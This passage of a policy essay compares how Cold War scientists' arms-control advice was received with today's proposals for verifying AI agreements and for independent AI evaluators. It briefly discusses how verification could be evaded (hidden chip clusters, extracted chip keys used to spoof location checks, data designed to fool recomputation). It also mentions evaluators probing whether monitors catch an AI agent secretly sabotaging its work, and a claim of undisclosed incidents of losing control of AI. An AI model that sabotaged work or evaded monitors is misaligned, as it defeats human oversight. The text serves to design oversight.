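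A working group of the Biological Weapons Convention's members has been discussing compliance and other reforms. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

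## Why some advice was believed and other advice set aside

An adviser is credible when decision-makers believe the advice, whether or not it is right. After 1945, American scientists repeatedly predicted that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb within five years of the first American test. It took four, yet the news surprised civilian and military leaders in Washington, according to Physics Today's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*. In 1959, by contrast, Carl Romney's estimate of how many earthquakes would be mistaken for explosions was far too high, but it helped shape the American negotiating position.

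Officials can also use technical work they do not trust, so use alone does not show that they found it credible. Van der Vink and Paine cite White House officials who privately told *Scientific American* that they wanted to appear to be making progress towards a test ban, to draw attention away from people working for a real one. Talks about measuring yields served that purpose whether or not the measurements were any good.

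It is therefore hard to tell from a decision whether a leader believed the advice behind it. The best evidence of belief comes from leaders who accepted advice they disliked, as Eisenhower did with the Nevada results that made a test ban look harder to monitor.

### The epistemic community argument

Political scientists have a general theory of how experts influence governments. Its standard statement is *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject. The theory is about epistemic communities, which Haas defines as networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

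1. Leaders face problems whose consequences they cannot foresee, so they turn to experts, especially after a crisis or a failed policy.
2. The experts share beliefs, so their advice points in one direction.
3. Experts carry those beliefs abroad through conferences, journals and joint research, and governments that accept them influence other governments.
4. Members of the community gain positions in ministries and international bodies, and policy follows their advice, sometimes long after the crisis has passed.

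Haas says he wants to explain influence, not "the correctness of the advice given". He calls knowledge "accepted belief", which may or may not be true.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applied the theory to nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to help them predict one and depended on abstract models. A group of American thinkers supplied the models. Governments selected and kept some of their ideas, which then spread to other countries. The argument against missile defences fits this account well, since it rested on reasoning about wars that had not happened, and Soviet scientists came to accept it some years after American ones had.

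### Leaders choose whom to ask

Leaders facing uncertainty do not turn to just any expert. Truman ignored Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, and paid little attention to other physicists. Oppenheimer lost his place as an adviser in 1954, after recommending against building the hydrogen bomb (von Hippel, 2024, *Not just Oppenheimer*).

*The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019) explains that officials tend to pick scientists who share their politics because those without technical training must rely on an adviser's political and scientific judgement together and cannot easily separate the two. Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted a test ban, and so did their science advisory committee. Shared assumptions make conversation easier, but they can let political preferences settle technical questions.

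A like-minded adviser is still useful, because their disagreement is very informative. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a ban can be monitored, and asks a scientist who favours one. The scientist might say "yes" nine times in ten if monitoring would work and six times in ten if it would not. A "yes" then raises the president's estimate only to 60 percent, while a "no" lowers it to 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bethe's defence of the cavity theory was so damaging to the case for a ban, and why testimony from Livermore that the Soviet Union was probably obeying the 150-kiloton limit deserved more attention than it got. Haas gives a similar example from the ozone negotiations of the 1980s, when a company's atmospheric scientists stood by findings that hurt its immediate business.

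Leaders also decide how much uncertainty matters. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two error in estimates of Soviet yields because they reasoned that sustained cheating would be detected and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration cited the same factor of two as a reason not to ratify the treaty. Seismologists had improved their methods in the meantime, so worse measurement cannot explain the change.

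Haas notes that leaders may consult experts to justify putting off a decision, or to have somebody to blame if a policy fails. But he adds that experts consulted for political reasons may still take policy somewhere the leaders did not intend. Eisenhower proposed the 1958 meeting of experts largely to answer a Soviet announcement, and the meeting produced a network design that diplomats argued over for three years.

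### Physicists who disagreed about policy

The claim that experts share beliefs looks weak for the United States in the 1950s. Gilpin (1962), in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, traced a bitter conflict among the scientists who advised on nuclear weapons. A Federation of American Scientists essay on the book, also titled *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, lists the three schools he identified. The control school hoped to limit nuclear weapons through agreements. The finite containment school accepted that the country needed them to hold back the Soviet Union, but thought a limited arsenal would be enough. The infinite containment school, which included Teller, thought no limit would be safe.

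Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* concluded that scientists' political advice could not be "considered Olympian". Levine, in *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review of Gilpin's book, agreed that technical advice and political choice cannot be separated, and thought this a problem for a democracy, where elected officials are supposed to make the choices. He also found Gilpin's own opinions particularly noticeable in his account of the first technical talks at Geneva, so Gilpin's warning that scientists' politics colour their advice applies to his own work too.

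Adler answers that the arms control community was a collection of factions with some common ground against their rivals. That is historically accurate, but it weakens the theory. If "the community" means whoever agreed, its members shared beliefs by definition, and the claim no longer helps predict how a new group of experts will behave.

The American evidence is consistent with a narrower version of this claim. Bethe and Latter shared standards of evidence and agreed about how an explosion behaves in a cavity, even though they disagreed about a test ban. Haas thinks that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new facts undermined their beliefs about causes, while an interest group would carry on. Bethe fits neither description, because he reported physics that was awkward for his position and went on supporting a ban.

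Haas writes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics usually settles the issue. That describes the years from 1959 to 1963 very well. His theory therefore mostly explains what happens after experts agree, and does little to explain how they reach agreement.

### How ideas crossed borders

Barth found that scientists' positions at the second Geneva meeting of 1959 followed nationality on every disputed point. Shared training in physics was not enough for one side to convince the other. The missile defence talks went better, perhaps because the participants met repeatedly over several years and were not negotiating a text that their governments would soon have to sign.

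Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's approval to discuss seismology even at an unofficial meeting. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) cites correspondence from the Soviet archives that followed the Geneva deadlock. Rotblat wrote to Topchiev on 5 January 1960, less than three weeks after the talks broke down, to suggest that a Pugwash meeting try to resolve the technical disagreements. On 26 January the president of the Soviet Academy and Fedorov, who had led the Soviet side at the failed talks, wrote to the Party's Central Committee proposing to send a delegation. The Party Secretariat had the matter on its agenda four weeks later.

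This makes influence hard to trace in either direction. Clavarino, a reviewer in the collection by Evangelista and colleagues, points out that scientists may have influenced governments while governments were influencing the network of scientists. When a Soviet physicist repeated an American argument in Moscow, he might have been persuading officials or reporting back to them.

### From belief to policy

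Evangelista argues that even when an idea reaches a leader, whether it becomes policy depends on the country's domestic institutions. He credits an international community of disarmament advocates with considerable success in changing Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence in the 1980s. As Soviet politics opened up after 1989, such advocates could promote their ideas more freely but had more trouble getting them adopted, probably because they now had to win over parliaments and parties instead of one sympathetic leader.

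Access to a powerful leader did not guarantee influence, though. Andrei Sakharov designed Soviet hydrogen bombs and had as much standing as any scientist in the country, but Khrushchev ignored his pleas for fewer high-yield tests, and Sakharov later became a dissident. Scientists could get a hearing more easily in the United States, but the result might not last. The JASON panel helped Clinton choose a complete test ban, which the Senate then voted down.

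von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk to the Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, gives more weight to the public. He asks whether politicians will listen to scientists, and answers that they are more likely to if the public is engaged. His clearest case is missile defence. American scientists had been criticising it for years when the Army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Residents objected, Congress began to listen to the critics, and it eventually turned against the system as too easy to defeat. By 1972 Nixon had little choice but to trade it for limits on the Soviet one.

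However, people in the suburbs did not want warheads near their homes, while the physicists were worried about the arms race. Public pressure got the physicists a hearing, even though most of the public did not share their argument.

The same was true in 1963. People were frightened of fallout, especially strontium-90, which a St. Louis survey had looked for in baby teeth. They got a treaty that dealt with fallout, and von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty rather than an arms control one. The huge movement of the early 1980s to freeze the arms race did not stop American tests, which continued until 1992. Diplomats adopted the seismologists' network of the 1990s and the chemists' inspection methods with much less public pressure. Public engagement seems to matter most when a legislature needs pushing, and least when officials already want an agreement and need a workable design.

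Events unrelated to scientific advice can also keep it from being acted on. During talks on a complete test ban in 1979, American negotiators proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet side accepted a few months later. Seismologists had not changed their views, but by then the Soviet Union had sent troops into Afghanistan, and new American export controls prevented Washington from supplying the equipment. Van der Vink and Paine count this as the United States backing away from its own proposal.

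### Who reports the influence

Most of what is known about scientists' influence comes from the scientists. Clavarino notes that Rotblat, one of Pugwash's founders, wrote many of the works about it. Evangelista had access to archives, but he also interviewed Rotblat, Doty and Velikhov, all of whom had reason to think their efforts had mattered.

Jacobson and Stein's book is unusually valuable on the test ban talks because they interviewed Eisenhower, who knew best which advice he believed. But they cite none of their interviews, so a reader cannot tell which statements rest on Eisenhower's word and which on an adviser's. Wiesner and Panofsky, among others, read at least part of the manuscript before publication.

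Historians who took no part help check the participants' accounts of their own importance. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* agrees with those accounts. It describes elite physicists using their influence to obtain stronger arms control, an effort that culminated in the 1963 treaty, but it leaves open how much of the treaty was due to fear of fallout.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because people write histories of groups that seem to have achieved something, and proposals that nobody took up leave few letters behind. In a longer study, Evangelista tried to correct for this by including issues on which no international network of scientists was active and issues on which Soviet policy did not soften. Few other writers on the subject have done so.

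### Twelve cases compared

The table compares twelve episodes on the same seven conditions. "Own data" means the advisers could examine the important data themselves. "Spoke against own side" means a prominent participant reported something unwelcome to his own cause, employer or government. "Acted on" means a government did roughly what the advice supported, though not necessarily because of the advice. "Late" means the condition was met only years later. Several entries are matters of judgement.

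| Case | Own data | Free to publish | Experts from rival states agreed | Spoke against own side | Physical trial | Leader wanted an answer | Lasting body | Acted on | Held up later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Part |
| Romney's earthquake estimate, 1959 | Yes | Part | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
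| Berkner panel's research plan, 1959 | Part | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second Geneva meeting, 1959 | Part | Part | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | No | Part |
| Missile defence talks, 1964-72 | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Late | Yes | Late | Untested |
| Seismologists on Soviet yields, 1977-90 | Yes | Yes | Late | Yes | Late | Late | No | Late | Yes |
| Private stations in Kazakhstan, 1986-89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Part | No | Part | Yes |
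| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976-96 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Late | Yes | Late | Yes |
| JASON on warheads, 1995 | Yes | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National Academies on the test ban, 2002 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical weapons inspections, 1974-93 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Late | Yes | Late | Yes |
| VEREX on biological weapons, 1992-93 | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | No | No | Untested |

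Advice was most likely to be acted on when a leader wanted an answer. The column for that factor matches the "Acted on" column in eleven of the twelve rows, more closely than any other. This match can't be taken at face value, because in some cases the main evidence that a leader wanted an answer is that he acted on one. The evidence is stronger where the request came before the advice, as it did for the Conference of Experts, the Berkner panel and JASON. A leader's interest can also lapse quickly, as it had by the time the National Academies' study appeared, when a president who opposed the treaty had taken office.

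Advice tended to be more accurate when the advisers had access to data and freedom to publish. The work of all five groups that fully had both has held up. Access to data was not enough by itself, since Romney had the best access in the country and was still wrong. Critics outside the Pentagon needed better records than those available in 1959 to show his error.

Governments did not act promptly and fully on the advice of any of the five groups that had both data and freedom to publish. The four groups whose advice they took up at once all faced some limits on what they could publish. This is probably because leaders who want an answer ask people they have appointed, who work with secret information and report to them. Researchers who publish on their own initiative have to wait until somebody in power is interested.

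A lasting body can keep advice usable until governments are ready to act on it. Such a body existed in three of the four cases in which governments acted late. The seismologists in Geneva had a design ready when negotiations opened in 1994, while VEREX had no such body behind it and had to begin again.

Agreement between experts from rival states matters when a decision needs the rival's signature. It made no difference to the Berkner panel's budget or Clinton's choice of a zero-yield ban, which the US government could decide alone. Even for treaties, such agreement was not always enough, as happened with VEREX. Advisers' statements against their own side were not associated with prompt action, and they appeared in cases that succeeded, stalled and failed.

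Twelve cases cannot show which of these conditions caused advice to be believed. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations never occurred in these cases. Several conditions also occur together. A lasting body collects data, and a field trial usually needs a government's permission, so a trial is a sign that some leader was already interested. The cases are not independent either, because people such as Bethe, Garwin and Panofsky appear in more than one.

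Comparisons within a single case are more reliable, and Haas recommends them. The verdict on the factor-of-two error changed between Ford and Reagan, which is good evidence that a leader's wishes affect what counts as adequate. Eisenhower changed his position on a complete ban between August 1958 and February 1960. The main other changes in that period were in the Nevada data and the cavity theory, so unwelcome evidence could also move a leader, at least one who had asked for it.

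## What AI verification would have to check

China and the United States reached several agreements about AI in the autumn of 2026, but none that either side could check. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what both leaders call "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

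The November promise would be among the hardest to verify because it concerns software inside weapons and command systems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. They think rules on AI in data centres, the focus of most technical proposals, could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

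A company trains a large AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. After training, the company runs copies of the model to answer users' requests, a stage called inference.

### Three possible rules

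Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of the other's next step. Large runs leave plenty of evidence, including thousands of chips, megawatts of power, heavy traffic between machines and a large staff.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would forbid training runs above a fixed size. Their limits differ a thousandfold, with one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The strictest is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is meant to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans. It would also require monitoring of any cluster at least as powerful as 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a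 unit of computing power.

A second possible rule would make developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Inspectors would need to confirm that the tested model is the one customers later use, since a developer could pass with a harmless version and sell another. They would also need good tests, because even an honest developer can run a test that fails to measure the danger.

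Governments might also limit the use of AI to do AI research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Research leaves much less evidence than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

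Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier still need large clusters. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If AI systems take over the research, inspectors could monitor what those systems are asked to do, which raises fewer legal objections than watching people. But AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers.

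### Four claims and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspector's task into four claims about any country that uses thousands of chips for months:

1. The work it declared happened as described.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

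A sensible cheater would target whichever claim is hardest to check, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | What it does | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make a chip run only approved system software and sign records of its work | Basic versions on sale; versions that could resist a rival state need research |
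| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Designs and small pilots |
| Power meters and other sensors | Estimate how much work the chips did | Meters exist; methods of turning readings into proof need research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
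| National intelligence | Search for violations without the other side's help | In use; findings are hard for others to check |

Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each participant independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, a secret project with 500 people would have a 99 percent chance of exposure, while one with 20 people would have an 18 percent chance. Real participants are not independent, since a government would pick loyal ones. Automating research would also reduce the number of people who know about a project.

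### Counting chips

Verification could start with each government declaring its AI chips. Inspectors would then visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none left. They would also track new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that physical inspections could begin immediately, and that more access can often make up for missing technology. But more access also exposes more secrets, which is why the Soviet Union and the United States argued for years over inspecting suspected nuclear tests.

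Chip production is concentrated enough to make tracking realistic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest circuits.

A chip could also report its location remotely. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If somebody extracts the key, a device elsewhere can answer in the chip's place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also suggests requiring owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. It rates both methods as novel and proposes testing them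 first on American export controls.

### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Developers could keep tamper-evident logs using hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A developer would give inspectors hashes of its code, data and weights at regular intervals. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the contents, but inspectors would notice if the developer later changed the files. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for such records and for cryptographic proofs that hide weights and data. A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the developer recorded it, so inspectors must also establish that the chips used that file.

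Verifiers could check a declared training run by picking random segments, rerunning them from saved snapshots in a data centre that both sides trust, and comparing the results. If 1 percent of the segments were false, checking 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. However, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and a developer might design data to fool the check. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data centre "a tall order", since both governments would have to believe that it leaks nothing.

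Repeating declared work does not show whether the chips also did undeclared work, so inspectors also need compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre could have done with the work it declared. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 percent of their time. An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the unaccounted 5 percent comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP a month. An undeclared run could pass a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within two months, but would need more than a year to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Chemical inspectors faced the same problem when they tried to account for phosphorus in a large plant.

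Sensors would help narrow the gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would carry all data into and out of a cluster and keep a record that inspectors could compare with the declared work. The design is still a schematic. According to nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a workshop of about 40 specialists favoured a similar approach, with devices that fit existing data centres and a sealed cluster to analyse the data. The aim is that neither government should have to trust the other's chips. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is piloting taps and repeated computation on one rack of chips.

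Power use and chip activity also give some indication of what a cluster is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training from such measurements with 95 percent accuracy when the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators trying to disguise their work.

Another method limits what chips can do instead of monitoring them. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The chips could still answer users because text takes little bandwidth. Producing 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, would need only 0.4 megabytes a second. Training across several groups requires exchanging updates to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one uncompressed exchange is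 about two terabytes, which would take 58 days at that speed. Newer training methods compress updates and exchange them less often, so a limit that works today might not work later.

For now, governments rely mostly on what companies tell them. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks and gives their developers extra duties. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical means of checking reported training figures. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are the least mature.

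### Data centres that nobody declared

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres locates only about 15 percent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unexplained.

Satellites can help find large AI chip clusters. A centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building its size. One with 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but this was a single study of centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods cannot rule out a deliberately hidden centre of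 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

How much this matters depends on the ceiling. The table assumes each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and does not account for the difficulty of coordinating many chips.

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
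| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

If training runs were capped at 10²⁷ operations, a government that could find every data centre with more than 10,000 H100s would have little to fear from smaller ones, but a cap of 10²⁴ would require it to find clusters that look like ordinary office equipment. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, but tracking cannot account for chips that were already missing when it began.

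### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and mostly in private hands, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and argues that these lessons can be useful despite the differences. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. Krawec (2026) takes this approach in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessing 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools one at a time.

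Nuclear tests are much easier to monitor from a distance than AI training, because an underground explosion sends out waves that any country can record without permission. A satellite may spot a data centre, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model, answering customers or forecasting the weather. In seismologists' terms, outsiders can detect a large data centre but cannot identify what it is doing without the owner's cooperation. An AI agreement would therefore have to start with the kind of access that the nuclear powers accepted at each other's missile bases only in 1987.

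Chips are easier to count than the microbes that biological weapons inspectors could not account for, because chips do not multiply and few factories can make them. Verifying them is therefore more like checking civilian nuclear material against declarations than like detecting secret nuclear tests. But a trained model is a file, so inspectors who know the location of every chip still cannot tell how many copies of the model exist.

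A fixed limit on training computation also allows more capable models over time. A 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as in 1974, but engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ two years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same abilities, and smaller clusters would be able to train dangerous models. Meanwhile, the largest ordinary models keep using more computation, so some experts want to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later be cheap to develop.

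Private ownership is less of a problem for verification than it may seem, since chemical companies accepted inspectors once they had helped write the rules. AI companies have more to lose from a leak than chemical companies did, because a rival could use stolen model weights immediately. A public statement by 1,171 AI company employees suggests that many of them want a way to slow down together.

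Speed is a more serious difficulty. Seismologists in Geneva spent twenty years preparing their network. Ansari cites estimates that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Chip production may be less concentrated by then. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a monitoring device for existing chips in under two years, which makes it more suitable for an early agreement.

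Finally, both sides must gain from restraint. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 treaty on long-range missiles scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, but they found that political conditions explain the outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. The strictest verification came from treaties in which Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand it. The researchers expect reporting rules to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to models and training data.

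Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. If neither country expects that, both may prefer advance notice to an emergency race after a surprise. Better monitoring cannot show which belief is right, but governments that already want warning could start with declared runs in large data centres, where the evidence is strongest.

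## Building independent technical capacity on AI

Before governments can rely on any of these checks, someone has to develop them, try to defeat them and report the results honestly. As of late 2026, most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, and outsiders can study the most advanced models only if a company lets them. Those outsiders face the same questions about money, data and freedom to publish as the scientists who advised on test bans did.

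### Public bodies

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Leading companies let it test their models before release, but they do so voluntarily.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The American concern was reasonable because some new models are good at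 breaking into computer systems. But a British institute with ample money and skilled staff had lost access because of a decision made in Washington. Bethe's panel in 1958 had a similar weakness, since almost all its detection data came from one Air Force office.

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models under voluntary agreements. IFP, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Direct access helped Killian, who could tell Eisenhower things the departments had not approved. But CAISI would still be a government office, and an administration that disliked its findings could keep them private.

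In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes to share testing methods. China is not a member.

Two international groups assess published research but do not test models themselves. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute, and the writers decide its content. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel, whose 40 members serve as individuals and summarise evidence without recommending policies. Both resemble the National Academies committees on the test ban, which could weigh evidence but did not design a monitoring system.

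University researchers are usually free to publish but rarely have access to unreleased models or enough computing power to build comparable ones. They can contribute more easily where the data are public. For example, Wan and colleagues' scoring of arms control agreements came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, where about 60 people, many of them graduate students, worked with the university's arms control datasets.

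| Body | Task | Money | Access to unreleased models | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Test models and study risks | British government | Voluntary, and exposed to American policy | The government, within its agreements with companies |
| CAISI | Test models and develop standards | US government | Voluntary | The government, within its agreements with companies |
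| Network of institutes | Share testing methods | Member governments | None of its own | Member governments |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research | Mainly the British government | None | The writers |
| UN scientific panel | Summarise research | UN and voluntary contributions | None | The panel |
| Private evaluators | Test models and companies' safety practices | Largely donations | By agreement with each company | Depends on the agreement |
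| University groups | Research | Mostly grants | Rare | The researchers |

None of these bodies combines secure funding, its own access to the data and full freedom to publish. Those with the most freedom to publish have the least access, and the others need a company's consent for the access they have.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models by sending them questions before release. This reveals little about how a company uses its own models, for example to write code or run experiments. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to go further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the idea as giving outsiders employee-like access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents. A company can also protect its secrets better if the evaluators work on its premises.

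Evaluators invited by an AI company resemble the resident inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants. But the regulator employs those inspectors and a plant cannot send them away, whereas an AI company can stop inviting its evaluators.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter setting out terms, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a coalition of groups that test AI. Its conditions include the following:

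- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or have other significant business with them.
- No payment should depend on what the evaluators find.
- The evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company should admit several organisations, which can report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- The evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms they accepted.

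The rule on payment would still let a company pay a flat fee, and an evaluator hoping for another contract would have a reason to be lenient. The forum's conditions would make such leniency easier to spot, because readers could see who paid and on what terms.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who once led a team evaluating models at Anthropic, signed the letter. In *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he said that evaluators also need protection from retaliation and must not be "politically captured". He added that OpenAI had not disclosed all its incidents of losing control of AI systems. Duvenaud used to work for a competitor, and outsiders cannot check his claim, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access to companies' incident records.

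On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought they might satisfy a weaker commitment OpenAI made in a White House accord, and hoped this first phase would lead to more.

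GovAI recommends that evaluators with access start by examining how a company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have an agreed way to report alarming findings to someone who can act on them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise the work around a company's own safety claims. A company might claim that its monitors would catch an AI agent secretly sabotaging its work, and the evaluators would try to prove the claim false. Nuclear safeguards work in a similar way, with inspectors checking a country's declaration against the evidence. Both approaches share a weakness, because evaluators would not test what a company does not declare.

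Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points to the risk that access will produce nothing useful. Carl Romney had access to the best data, but his earthquake estimate was still far too high.

Whether evaluations change what companies do is also hard to establish. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from the Belfer Center, had to rely on public evidence of how companies responded. Legislators may eventually require companies to be evaluated. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Such audits would secure access for evaluators, but they would also make evaluation a regular business, with the companies as the likely customers.

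### Who pays the evaluators

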